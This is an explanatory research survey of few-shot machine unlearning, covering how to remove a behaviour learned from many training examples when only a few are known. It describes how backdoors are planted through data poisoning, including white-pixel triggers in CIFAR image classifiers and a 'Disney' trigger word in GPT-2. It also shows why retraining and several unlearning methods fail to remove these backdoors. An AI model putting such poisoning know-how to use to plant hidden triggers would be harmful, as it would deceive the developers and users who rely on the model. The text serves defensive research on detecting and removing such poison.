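# Few-shot unlearning: removing a behaviour from a model when only some of its training examples are known

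## The problem: many examples taught the behaviour, few are known

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Most of this research assumes that the developer can list every example to remove. Few-shot unlearning is the case where the developer can list only a few of these examples but wants to remove the effect of all of them.

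*Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (Yoon, Nam and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The collection includes hundreds of sevens written with a bar through the stem, and the researchers labelled all of them 2. A classifier trained on this data read 99.4% of the other test images correctly and none of the crossed sevens. Suppose someone notices the fault, finds a handful of the mislabelled images and wants to undo their effect. If they delete that handful and retrain, hundreds of crossed sevens labelled 2 remain in the data, and the new classifier may well still read crossed sevens as twos.

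D is the whole training data. The behaviour is the pattern in the model's outputs that some of those examples taught it, here reading a crossed seven as a 2. The full set, S-full, contains every example in D that teaches the behaviour. The known set, S, is the part of the full set that someone has found and can give to an unlearning method; most papers call it the forget set. The retain set is the rest of D, a slightly misleading name because it still contains all the bad examples that nobody found. The discovery rate, α, is the size of the known set divided by the size of the full set. If 15 of 500 mislabelled sevens are known, α is 0.03, and the other 485 are in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues use this 3% rate in their main few-shot experiments.

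Yoon and colleagues give two ordinary reasons why so few of the examples are known. Training pipelines often feed a model many randomly cropped copies of each image, and without a log of the crops, nobody can recover every copy of a bad image. Other models learn from a stream of data that their operators never store, for lack of space or for privacy.

The problem is worse when someone plants bad training examples deliberately, which is called poisoning, because the attacker has good reason to make them hard to find. One common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might add pictures of road signs with a small yellow square stuck on them, all labelled as speed limits. The resulting model reads ordinary signs correctly but reads any sign with the square as a speed limit. An auditor who finds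 three of those pictures knows that something is wrong but not how many more there are.

The examples of a backdoor share a trigger, which a method can use to get from the known examples to the unknown ones. Random labelling errors have no such shared feature, so finding a cat labelled "chair" doesn't help identify other mislabelled images. A behaviour's regularity is the degree to which its examples resemble one another. Crossed sevens have fairly high regularity because they share both the bar and the wrong label.

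### Two goals under one name

The literature describes two possible goals for a method that receives the 15 known sevens, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) names them untraining and unlearning. Untraining removes the influence of the known examples alone, while unlearning treats them as a sample and removes the influence of everything that taught the behaviour.

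Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model it produces from D. Let U be the method that alters this model after training. The symbol ∖ means "without".

| | Untraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| What the method receives | A(D), S, D | A(D), S, D |
| What its output should match | A(D ∖ S) | A(D ∖ S-full) |
| With 15 of 500 crossed sevens known | a model trained with 485 mislabelled sevens | a model trained with none |

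The middle row shows the retraining reference, which is the model that training from scratch without a given set would have produced. The top row is the same in both columns, so a method's input doesn't determine which of the two goals applies.

"Match" needs some care, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so A(D) is strictly a distribution over models. For untraining, Triantafillou and colleagues take over a definition from earlier work that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how little one record may alter a result. For every set R of possible models it requires

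Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions coincide; small values allow small differences. For unlearning the paper leaves the measure of closeness open and describes its definition as a sketch.

At α = 1 the known set is the full set, so the two goals are the same. Triantafillou and colleagues allow only one other case where the goals coincide, which is when removing S destroys the structure of the full set, and they hold that this will not occur in practice. That seems a little too strong. A backdoor that needs a minimum number of poisoned examples might well fail to form if an auditor had found and removed most of them. But this exception hardly matters when α is 0.03.

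### What one example contributes

Whether untraining does anything at all depends on how much the known examples affected the model in the first place. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with two quantities from earlier work. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that a model trained on all of D gives that example its training label, minus the same probability for a model trained on D without that one example:

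mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f trained on D, − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f trained on D ∖ {xᵢ}

Cross-influence is the same subtraction with a different example under test. The example xᵢ is again the one left out, but the question is now what the models output on some other example xⱼ:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f trained on D, − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f trained on D ∖ {xᵢ}

To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer trains 100 models with a certain example and 100 without it, then counts how many in each group give the example its training label.

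| Example left out | Example tested | Models giving the label, with it | Models giving the label, without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat labelled "chair" | the same cat | 96 | 2 | memorisation score 0.94 |
| a crossed seven labelled 2 | the same seven | 99 | 98 | memorisation score 0.01 |
| a crossed seven labelled 2 | another crossed seven labelled 2 | 99 | 99 | cross-influence 0.00 |

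The cat labelled as a chair has a high score because a model would call it a chair only if it had trained on that very picture. The crossed seven scores close to zero because a model can learn to recognise it from the 499 others.

Untraining the cat means making the model lose an answer it could have learned only from that example, while its other outputs can stay the same. For the crossed seven, the retraining reference also answers 2, so untraining it should leave the model unchanged. An example can also affect the model's answers on both itself and its neighbours. If a collection contains only two photographs of a rare bird, removing one may make the model lose its answer on both.

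Unlearning the behaviour from that same crossed seven, however, requires a large change, even though the example has almost no influence of its own. The reference is a model that never saw any crossed seven labelled 2, while the current model answers 2 about 99 times in 100. The large change is consistent with the example's small influence because both scores describe removing one example while all the others stay in place, and they do not add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

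An appendix by Yoon and colleagues gives real figures for a case where the crossed sevens are correctly labelled, so the behaviour to be removed is reading them correctly. The original classifier read 98.54% of them correctly. After retraining without 3% of them, the figure was 100%, a difference that looks like ordinary variation between runs. After retraining without any of them, it fell to 74.45%. It presumably stayed that high because the classifier had learned most of what it needed from uncrossed sevens. An unlearning method that lowered the figure to zero would therefore have removed more than it should, since its target is the model retrained without any crossed sevens.

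Differential privacy is the extreme case. A model trained under it can depend only slightly on any single example, so untraining one example requires no change. The guarantee weakens for larger groups, with the standard bound going from ε for one example to kε for k examples. As Triantafillou and colleagues observe, such a model may still have learned the behaviour very well from the whole group, and unlearning it would still require altering the model heavily.

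Success on the known set is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is gone. A membership inference attack, which tests whether a given example was in the training data, can fail on all 15 known sevens while the classifier still misclassifies the other 485. The generalisation gap is the difference between how often a method removes the behaviour on the known set and how often it does so on unseen instances. If a classifier stops answering 2 on 95% of the known sevens and 30% of the unseen ones, the gap is 65 percentage points.

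### Objections to the distinction, and its limits

Researchers already use "data unlearning" for removing particular records and "class" or "concept unlearning" for removing something broader. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these terms leave unclear whether they describe the input or the result. Both procedures start by giving an algorithm a list of examples, and the algorithm may then change nothing, remove only what was peculiar to those examples, or remove a whole concept. The terms "untraining" and "unlearning" avoid this ambiguity because each comes with a reference model. This argument seems right. It also allows that an untraining method may sometimes remove the entire behaviour by luck, much as training on a finite sample often produces learning that extends beyond it.

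The other objection they consider is that papers don't need a shared vocabulary as long as each one states its own setting. They reply, mostly on practical grounds, that common definitions would make it easier to share findings, choose suitable tests and see which questions are still open. That is true, but it only partly answers the objection. By their own account, earlier work on corrupted training data had already separated "full discovery" from "partial discovery" and found that methods built for full discovery fail badly in partial discovery. Clear statements of the setting were enough to produce that result. They say the earlier work didn't explain why the methods failed, which is that they were aimed at A(D ∖ S).

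Researchers also disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term for retraining equivalence on a precisely specified set of examples, which is exactly what Triantafillou and colleagues would rename untraining. (This is Sangyeon Yoon, not the Youngsik Yoon of the crossed-sevens example.) They object to language-model papers that use the term for refusals, filters and edited facts, and that often count a missing answer as success without comparing the model to a retrained one. They call qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" a "reasonable compromise", provided that each comes with its own guarantee and baseline.

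Few-shot unlearning fits awkwardly into that scheme. If the scheme is applied to the 15 known sevens, the proper reference is a classifier trained on the other 485, which still reads crossed sevens as twos. Yoon, Jun and No also hold that unlearning should not suppress an ability that the reference has, so a perfect result by their standard would leave the fault in place. They do discuss backdoors, and reason that unlearning equivalent to retraining without the poisoned data should also remove the planted behaviour. That follows only if the specified set includes all or nearly all of the poison. In the few-shot case, the target is a definite subset of the training data, as they want, but nobody can list all its members.

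Triantafillou and colleagues admit the main limit of their definition, which is that S-full may be impossible to specify, because a partial sample can fit more than one behaviour. Fifteen crossed sevens labelled 2 are consistent with the rule "crossed sevens become 2", but also with "all sevens become 2" and "digits with a bar become 2", and each rule has a different full set. Yoon and colleagues deal with this by defining the set to erase as an extension of the known set, made up of examples similar to those in it. This gives a method something to compute, but raises the question of what counts as similar.

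Some abilities have no natural full set of training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which an image model could learn from almost any of its training pictures. Removing every picture that contributed would leave nothing to train on, so they exclude such general capabilities from the definition. Language models raise a more practical difficulty, because researchers usually start from a large pretrained model whose training data they do not control, and the examples they supply for removal may never have been part of that data. The definition could be widened to include outside examples, but researchers would still be unable to obtain the reference model. Where retraining is infeasible, Yoon, Jun and No recommend an explicitly stated substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before the unwanted data was introduced.

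Even a complete list does not always determine what the model should output. Yoon and colleagues trained classifiers without any crossed sevens and tracked how they labelled those images during training. In several runs the label changed from one digit to another between passes through the data. The data did not determine an answer, so the reference had no stable one. Their formulation therefore adds an intention to the request, which states how the model should respond once the old response is gone. The requester may leave the response open, ask for the outputs of an untrained network to protect privacy, rule out the old label, or supply the correct one. The ideal model is the one trained from scratch on D′ᵣ ∪ I′, where D′ᵣ is the training data minus the extended set and I′ is the extended set's inputs with their intended responses. Supplying correct labels is meant to achieve healing, which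 means restoring the right output on the affected inputs. A classifier that stops reading a crossed seven as a 2 and instead reads it as a 4 has lost the behaviour but has not healed. Both removal and healing must also preserve the model's utility, meaning its performance on inputs unrelated to the behaviour.

Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by planting the behaviour themselves. Unlike the developer of a real system, they then know exactly which examples are in S-full, so they can train the reference model and hide most of the bad examples from the method under test.

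### Other uses of "few-shot"

So far, "few" has referred to the number of known bad examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use it this way for cases where S is very small relative to S-full. At the extreme, De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*, try to make a model forget a person's identity using only one picture.

Other work uses "few" to describe the examples the model should keep learning from. In *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) study what they call the few-shot zero-glance setting, where the developer still has a small part of the retained data and none of the data to be forgotten. They read European data protection law as requiring a company to erase personal data first and repair the model afterwards, so the repair must proceed without that data. Their method trains a generator to produce artificial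 images, gives these the label of the unwanted class and fine-tunes the model on them at a high learning rate, together with the few retained images. A gentler round of fine-tuning on the retained images alone then repairs the other classes. The method works with 5% of the original data. The problem is hard, but the target is an entire class, such as all images labelled "truck", so the label identifies every example and none has to be discovered, unlike the crossed sevens, which have no label of their own.

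The two meanings can overlap, which is probably how the confusion arose. Yoon and colleagues assume that the developer has the trained model and a few bad examples but no longer has the training data, so good and bad examples are both scarce. Song and colleagues therefore cite that line of work as few-shot unlearning in their own sense, which is that original training data in general is scarce.

A third usage of "few-shot" comes from language-model prompting, where it means a few worked examples placed in the model's input. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each prompt starts with the training examples to be forgotten, with their labels randomly changed, followed by other examples with correct labels and then the query. The changed labels lower the model's confidence on the chosen examples, and the correctly labelled examples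 keep it from falling too far. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this elicits wrong outputs, which is not true forgetting. The objection has some force, though Pawelczyk and colleagues do not count a wrong answer as success in itself. They test whether the model's losses on the chosen examples resemble those of models that never trained on them. By that standard, their goal is untraining for sets of 1 to 20 examples, and it does not extend to related examples that have not been found.

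Plain instructions can serve a similar purpose. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that prompts and output filters achieved results comparable to fine-tuning. They took this partly as a sign that the usual measures don't distinguish the two approaches well. But a prompt or filter works only while it is in place, so if a developer uses one to suppress a backdoor, anyone who runs the same weights without it still gets the backdoor.

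## Why retraining without the known examples fails

If a developer deletes 15 mislabelled sevens and retrains, the model relearns the fault from the other 485. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how many bad examples a developer must find before retraining starts to work. They tested two kinds of bad data and found that, for a planted trigger, the developer must find nearly all the examples.

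They call the task corrective unlearning because the aim is to correct a model's outputs, not to protect privacy. In their set-up, the developer carefully inspects a random part of the training data, so the known set is a uniform random sample of the full set. This assumption is favourable, because a developer tipped off about one bad website, for instance, might find examples that are similar to each other but not much like the rest.

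### The corrective unlearning benchmark

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Goel and colleagues corrupted the datasets in two ways.

The backdoor was planted in 1% of the training images by turning 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom-right corner (about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image) and changing its label to class zero ("airplane" in CIFAR-10). A classifier trained on the resulting dataset classifies almost any image with the white pixels as an airplane.

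The other manipulation, the interclass confusion test, changes only labels. The researchers picked two classes in each dataset, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100, and swapped the labels on half the images in each class. The swapped labels make up 1% of CIFAR-100 but 10% of CIFAR-10, where swapping fewer had too weak an effect to give clear results. For both manipulations, they varied the discovery rate α from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

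Two measures describe the outcome. Let M = U(A(D), S, D) be the model after unlearning, and let the affected inputs be all those on which the behaviour can appear, which means every image with the white pixels, or every cat and dog. With y as the correct label of x,

corrected accuracy(α) = Pr[M(x) = y | x is an affected input]

retain accuracy(α) = Pr[M(x) = y | x is not an affected input]

Healing and utility both depend on α because the known set S grows with it. For the main results, Goel and colleagues estimate them on test images that no model trained on. Corrected accuracy measures healing, since only the correct label counts. Retain accuracy measures utility but does not use the retain set, despite its name. They suggest ranking methods by the smallest α at which corrected accuracy reaches a fixed fraction, such as 0.9, of what retraining achieves when the full set is known.

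### How many leftovers are enough

Retraining without the known poisoned images gave the highest corrected accuracy of any method when the developer knew all of them. It gave no improvement over the original model when the developer knew less than 80% of them, and even 80% was not enough to remove the backdoor. If 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, removing 80% of the poisoned ones still leaves 100 in the training set, which helps explain this result.

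| Discovery rate α | Poisoned images known | Poisoned images left | Share of the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 450 | 0.90% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 0.50% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 0.10% |
| 1.0 | 500 | 0 | 0% |

An appendix reports similar trends when only 100 images, 0.2% of the data, are poisoned. So 100 images are apparently enough to plant this backdoor, and a developer who finds 400 of 500 poisoned images still leaves that many in the data. This suggests that whether retraining works depends less on the share of poisoned images found than on the number left. If so, retraining could fail even for a developer who found 900 of 1,000 poisoned images.

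Most unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model with less computation. In these experiments, retraining took about 50 minutes and fine-tuning about 11, but the retrained model that fine-tuning was meant to approximate still had the backdoor. Goel and colleagues say that partial knowledge makes the problem statistical as well as computational, since a method has to infer something about bad examples that nobody has identified.

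### Fine-tuning, Scrub and Bad Teacher

Goel and colleagues also tested three methods that train on the retain set and use less compute. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on that set, in the hope that the model will forget examples it is no longer trained on. They ran it for 1,000 steps, a quarter of the original training on CIFAR-10.

Scrub alternates between pushing the model away from its original answers on the known examples and training it on the retain set, with both that set's labels and the original model's outputs as targets. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the known examples and the original model on everything else.

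Fine-tuning, Scrub and Bad Teacher all failed to remove the backdoor reliably at low discovery rates. Scrub did better than fine-tuning on the backdoor and worse on the swapped labels, and Bad Teacher did poorly on both. Much of the reason is how the methods are designed. At α = 0.1, 450 poisoned images are left undiscovered, all labelled "airplane", and the original model also classifies them as airplanes. Fine-tuning trains on those labels, Bad Teacher copies the original model's outputs, and Scrub does both, so all three methods train the model to keep the behaviour. Bad Teacher also trains the model to give random answers on the known examples, so it doesn't teach the correct answers even when every affected example is known.

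None of this showed up in retain accuracy. The table shows the change in retain accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, averaged over all discovery rates.

| Method | Backdoor (original model 90.52%) | Swapped labels (original model 92.36%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| Scrub | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.29 | +0.23 |

In the backdoor column, every method slightly improved the model's test accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only that would conclude that the repair had worked.

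PCam is a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue with two labels, for whether or not an image shows metastatic cancer. The researchers tested only the backdoor on it. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher again did poorly until the developer knew most of the poison, but this time Scrub improved markedly at lower discovery rates. Goel and colleagues had predicted this. Scrub pushes the model away from the wrong label, and with two classes the only other label is the right one. With ten classes, pushing the model away from "airplane" leaves nine other labels and no indication of which is correct. Scrub's success on PCam is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a hundred classes.

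### Why the swapped labels behaved differently

On the cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as α rose, whereas on the backdoor it stayed flat for a long stretch. The label counts may explain the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and the manipulation labels 2,500 of them "dog". The retain set still has 2,000 mislabelled cats and 2,500 correct ones at α = 0.2, but only 500 mislabelled cats at α = 0.8. Each mislabelled cat that is found and removed therefore raises the share of cats with the correct label.

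Every image with the white pixels in the retain set is labelled "airplane", whether there are 450 such images or 100, and no correctly labelled image contains them. Deleting known examples therefore reduces the evidence for the backdoor but still leaves no evidence against it.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) generalise this kind of difference by placing each unlearning problem on two dimensions, discovery rate and regularity. They argue that discovery rate alone cannot explain when methods fail, because some methods do well at low discovery rates on one kind of bad data but fail on another kind even when the full set is known. Their experiments use three levels of regularity: random label changes (low), swapped labels between two classes (medium), and a trigger with a fixed wrong label (high).

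For a numerical measure they recommend the consistency score, which they adapt from earlier work on how typical a training example is. For a bad example x with its wrong label y, it is

C(x, y) = average over n, and over random subsets Dₙ, of Pr[f(x) = y], f trained on Dₙ ∖ {(x, y)}

Here n runs from 0 to the size of the full set, and Dₙ is a random sample of n bad examples. The score measures how often models learn to give x its wrong label from other bad examples, without training on x. A crossed seven labelled 2 should score high, and a cat labelled "chair" should score close to zero.

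The score makes more sense if the clean data stay in the training set throughout. Taken literally, the formula describes training on bad examples alone, and a classifier that had seen only images labelled "airplane" would label every image "airplane", with or without white pixels. Schoepf and colleagues don't compute the score for their own tasks, but they note that consistency scores already published for CIFAR-10 put the tasks in the same order.

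With the clean data in place, the score relates directly to retraining. At discovery rate α, retraining leaves n = (1 − α) × |S-full| bad examples in the data, and the probability inside the formula at that n is the chance that the retrained model misclassifies an affected image it has not trained on. For an image with white pixels, this probability is close to zero at n = 0 and presumably very high by n = 100. For a randomly mislabelled cat, it stays near zero at every n. Because the score averages over the whole range of n, it does not show where the probability rises steeply, so two behaviours with the same score could need very different discovery rates.

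### What leftover examples teach

Suppose a developer finds and deletes 400 poisoned images, then retrains with another 100 still in the data. One of the 100 shows a truck and another a frog, but all of them have the white pixels and the label "airplane". The objects don't predict that label, because thousands of other trucks and frogs are labelled correctly. The white pixels do predict it, since they appear only in the poisoned images. Learning to connect them with "airplane" therefore lowers the loss on all 100 images and raises it on no clean image. The model then applies that connection to any image with the pixels, including the 400 that the developer deleted.

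Random label errors share no such feature, so the model can fit each one only by memorising that image. If the developer finds 400 of 500 mislabelled images, deletes them and retrains, the model memorises the other 100 again. It will misclassify those 100 but classify most of the deleted 400 correctly, and Schoepf and colleagues hold that the harm is limited to the 100 images that remain.

A moderately regular behaviour can also act like random errors when it has few training examples. When Goel and colleagues swapped labels on only 1% of CIFAR-10 (250 cats and 250 dogs), the models gave wrong answers on the mislabelled training images, but their answers on unseen cats and dogs hardly changed. The same number of images was easily enough to plant a backdoor, because no correctly labelled examples contradicted it.

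Regularity also affects how hard unlearning is, but the effect depends on the goal. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that for most algorithms, examples are harder to unlearn the more the model has memorised them. They measure success against a model retrained without exactly those examples, so their result concerns untraining. By that measure, random errors are hard to unlearn and a few images from a large backdoor are easy, but the backdoor is the harder problem for a developer who wants to remove the entire behaviour.

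Schoepf and colleagues ran all three tasks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad examples and ten discovery rates from 0.1 to 1.0. They measured healing on the bad training images, both known and unknown, because random label errors hardly affect the model's predictions on unseen images. The table gives their averages for a full-sized ResNet-9, a small image classifier.

| Method | Bad examples healed | Accuracy on clean test images |
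|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 15.24% | 90.87% |
| Scrub | 26.97% | 91.55% |
| Bad Teacher | 31.18% | 91.28% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.82% | 91.59% |
| Retraining | 44.13% | 91.46% |

The average discovery rate over these runs is 55%, so a method that corrected 91% of the examples it was given, and none of the others, would average about 50%. Retraining does worse than that, probably because of the trigger task. Even the images that the developer found in that task still contain the trigger, so the retrained model still misclassifies them. The averages also don't show how suddenly retraining fails as the discovery rate falls. Schoepf and colleagues report that the failure is more sudden when the behaviour is more regular.

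A smaller network helps with random errors but not with the trigger. At half capacity, the original model already gave correct answers on 35.33% of the bad examples, because it had less room to memorise individual mistakes. Reducing the capacity further did not help against the trigger, which a network learns as it learns any useful visual feature.

Another experiment by Schoepf and colleagues supports the idea that the number of bad examples left in the training data matters. They used only 100 bad examples on Imagenette, a small collection of ordinary photographs. The gap between methods narrowed, and on the trigger task the methods kept working at lower discovery rates than before. The researchers attribute this to having fewer examples left to teach the model the behaviour again. The dataset also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

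### Failures when every poisoned example is known

The failures described so far occur because retraining leaves bad examples in the data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) studies a different failure, which occurs even when the developer knows the full set of bad examples (α = 1). Retraining without that set is then the right target, and the paper uses it as the standard for judging eight unlearning methods, each limited to 10% of the compute used in the original training. No method came close to that standard against all the attacks tested.

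They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of CIFAR-10, and also a set of film reviews on which they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs, another makes the model misclassify one chosen image, and a third is a backdoor that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a review contains the word "Disney".

Accuracy after the general attack depended heavily on the repair method. With 1,250 poisoned images, test accuracy fell to 69.62%. Ten passes of fine-tuning on the clean remainder raised it to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. Continuing to train only the last few layers left it at 63.80%, lower than before the repair, and retraining those layers from scratch left it at 43.26%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that Scrub completely failed against this attack, but in their own table it reached 84.15%, not far behind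 fine-tuning. They placed no limit on how strongly the attack could alter an image, and admit that this may be unrealistic.

Fine-tuning did not have the same success against the other attacks. It kept test accuracy high but usually left the targeted errors in place. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the known examples, removed some of the targeted poison from the image classifier but lowered test accuracy by well over 10 points. It brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. The targeted attack worked on only about 30 of the 100 images the researchers aimed it at, so these results are based on a limited number of cases.

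Their fourth attack is really a measuring device. They add independent random noise ξ, with standard deviation σ, to each of 750 training images and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they take the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original clean image, and compute

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

If the model keeps no trace of the noise, the statistic I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A remaining trace moves the mean away from 0. In one test, the mean was 0.346 from 0 before unlearning and 0.234 from 0 after noisy fine-tuning, the method that left the weakest trace on CIFAR-10, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Most of the methods appeared to have worked when tested with an ordinary membership inference attack on the same kind of model.

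A shared pattern can't explain the failure, because each poisoned image receives its own noise. Leftover poison can't explain it either, because the developer knows all the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that poison moves a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a short repair cannot move them back. When they tested this with a linear classifier on top of a trained network's features, removing 384 poisoned examples shifted the classifier much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

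The second hypothesis is that poison moves the weights in a direction along which training on clean data barely moves them. In a small linear regression problem, the direction of each training step on clean data was almost at right angles to the direction needed to undo the poison. This would also explain why fine-tuning does so little to remove a trigger. Clean photographs do not contain the white pixels, so training on them does little to change the weights that respond to those pixels. But the evidence for both hypotheses comes from linear models, which have a single best solution, and deep networks may behave differently.

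A developer who knows only a few of the poisoned examples has to deal with both this weakness of the methods that use less compute than retraining and the poisoned examples still in the training data. Imitating retraining more closely would not counter the effect of those remaining examples.

### What changed after 2024

The 2024 benchmark's ranking of methods is now out of date. The benchmark covered small image classifiers and two deliberately simple manipulations, and it left out gradient ascent. Schoepf and colleagues later found that gradient ascent, which uses only the known set, healed 51.98% of bad examples on average in the full-sized ResNet-9, compared with 44.13% for retraining. Gradient ascent also reduced clean accuracy from 90.87% to 85.85%.

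Goel and colleagues found one exception to the general failure. Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the known examples, removed the white-pixel backdoor with only 10% of the poison known, but it did not help with the swapped labels and it harmed utility. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method within months and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. In 2025, Schoepf and colleagues reported strong results at all three levels of regularity with REM, which diverts the behaviour into extra parameters and then discards those parameters.

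Unlearning can fail even when the developer knows all the poisoned examples. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, assumes this full knowledge, yet its results vary widely with the type of attack and the setting. One method kept its test accuracy when removing 2,500 flipped labels from CIFAR-10 but not when removing 5,000.

Later work has not made retraining effective, and better algorithms could hardly do so, because the remaining data still contain undiscovered bad examples. Schoepf and colleagues saw the same weakness in a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, which they trained on photographs of house numbers. Averaged over the three tasks and ten discovery rates, retraining raised the share of correct answers on bad examples only from 59.44% to 65.33%. Methods that don't use the retain set avoid this problem, but they have no clean data to repair the damage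 they do to other outputs. If they use the retain set for that repair, the undiscovered examples in it can teach the model the behaviour again.

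## Recovering the missing examples

A developer could use the known examples to recover the missing ones, then unlearn with a nearly complete set. The developer can search the training data if they still exist, or otherwise try to generate substitutes from the trained model.

### Generating substitutes from the trained model

A trained classifier holds much information about its training images. Model inversion aims to recover some of it by searching for inputs that the classifier responds to as it would to training data. Yoon and colleagues built their few-shot method on this idea. In their setting, the developer has only the trained classifier f and the known set S, for example 15 crossed sevens labelled 2. The method trains a generator to produce imitation training images, separates the generated images that resemble S from the rest, and fine-tunes the classifier on both groups.

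The generator G is a small neural network that turns random noise z and a requested class y into an image G(z, y). On MNIST, the classes are the ten digits plus an eleventh, y⁺, for images like those in S. G(z, 3) should look like a training image labelled 3, and G(z, y⁺) should look like a crossed seven.

S contains the only real images to compare the generator's output with, so the generator learns from six losses, each based on something the developer knows or assumes about the lost data.

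| Loss | What it penalises | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | large jumps between neighbouring pixels | natural images are mostly smooth |
| Diversity | near-identical images from different noise | the training data were varied |
| Entropy | images that f does not assign to the requested class (for y⁺, to the label in S) | f fits most of its training data |
| Augmentation | images that f classifies differently after a flip, rotation or crop | f trained on images altered in these ways |
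| Target statistics | y⁺ images whose average features differ from those of S | S shows what the bad examples look like |
| Batch normalisation | images whose average features differ from those of the whole training set | f still stores these averages |

The augmentation loss for a generated image x is

ℓ_aug(x) = Σ_φ ‖f(x) − f(φ(x))‖²

where φ runs over the alterations used in training. The target-statistics loss is new in this method. For a batch B⁺ of images generated under the class y⁺, it is

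ℓ_tar(B⁺) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(B⁺) − μ_l(S)‖²

where μ_l is the average output of the classifier's l-th layer over a set of images. It compares layer outputs instead of pixels because the generator should produce images with the same content as S, not copies of it. Yoon and colleagues leave variances out of the comparison, since an estimate from a handful of images would be unreliable.

The last loss in the table relies on the batch normalisation layers in many image networks. These layers rescale their inputs using a running mean and variance of the training data, which remain stored in the model after the data are gone. The loss pulls the mean and variance of the generated images towards the stored values.

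### Sorting the generated images

Some generated images are implausible, so the method first discards any for which f's predictions have low confidence, with or without augmentation, and any whose predicted label changes under augmentation. It then uses f's predicted probabilities as labels for the remaining images.

The method then has to pick out the imitation crossed sevens. It cannot rely on the class requested for each image, because the faulty classifier reads crossed sevens as twos. A request for a 2 can therefore produce a crossed seven that satisfies the entropy loss perfectly. If that image stayed among the clean ones with the label 2, fine-tuning on it would teach the model the fault again.

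Yoon and colleagues therefore measure how far each image lies from S in the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two samples differ, with a kernel that makes the distance change abruptly near any image in S. The sorted distances of the generated images form a curve with a sharp bend, and a knee-point detector sets the threshold there. Images below the threshold stand in for the full set, and the rest for the clean data. A developer can also choose the threshold by looking at the sorted images.

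This step extends a few known examples to the rest. It counts examples as similar if the faulty classifier represents them in much the same way.

### Relearning under four intentions

The final step depends on how the classifier should respond to crossed sevens afterwards.

- For plain deletion, the classifier trains on the target-like images with random labels for a few passes, which Yoon and colleagues call scrubbing, and then fine-tunes on the clean images alone.
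- For privacy, scrubbing comes first again, but the target-like images stay in the fine-tuning data with the outputs of an untrained network as their labels.
- To rule out the old label, fine-tuning pushes the probability of "2" on the target-like images towards zero.
- To correct the fault, fine-tuning uses the target-like images with the label 7.

Scrubbing was essential for plain deletion. In a test of erasing the whole class of nines with 3% of them known, accuracy on nines fell to 0.00% with scrubbing, but fine-tuning on the other digits without scrubbing left it at 96.71%.

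The table gives the results for the mislabelled crossed sevens. The original classifier misclassified all of them and scored 99.4% on the other test images. Each reference model was trained from scratch with the intention applied to every mislabelled seven.

| Intention | Reference, crossed sevens read correctly | Method with all targets known | Method with 3% known | Other images, 3% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
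| Plain deletion | 74.5% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 98.5% |
| Untrained outputs | 19.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 97.6% |
| "Not a 2" | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Correct label | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

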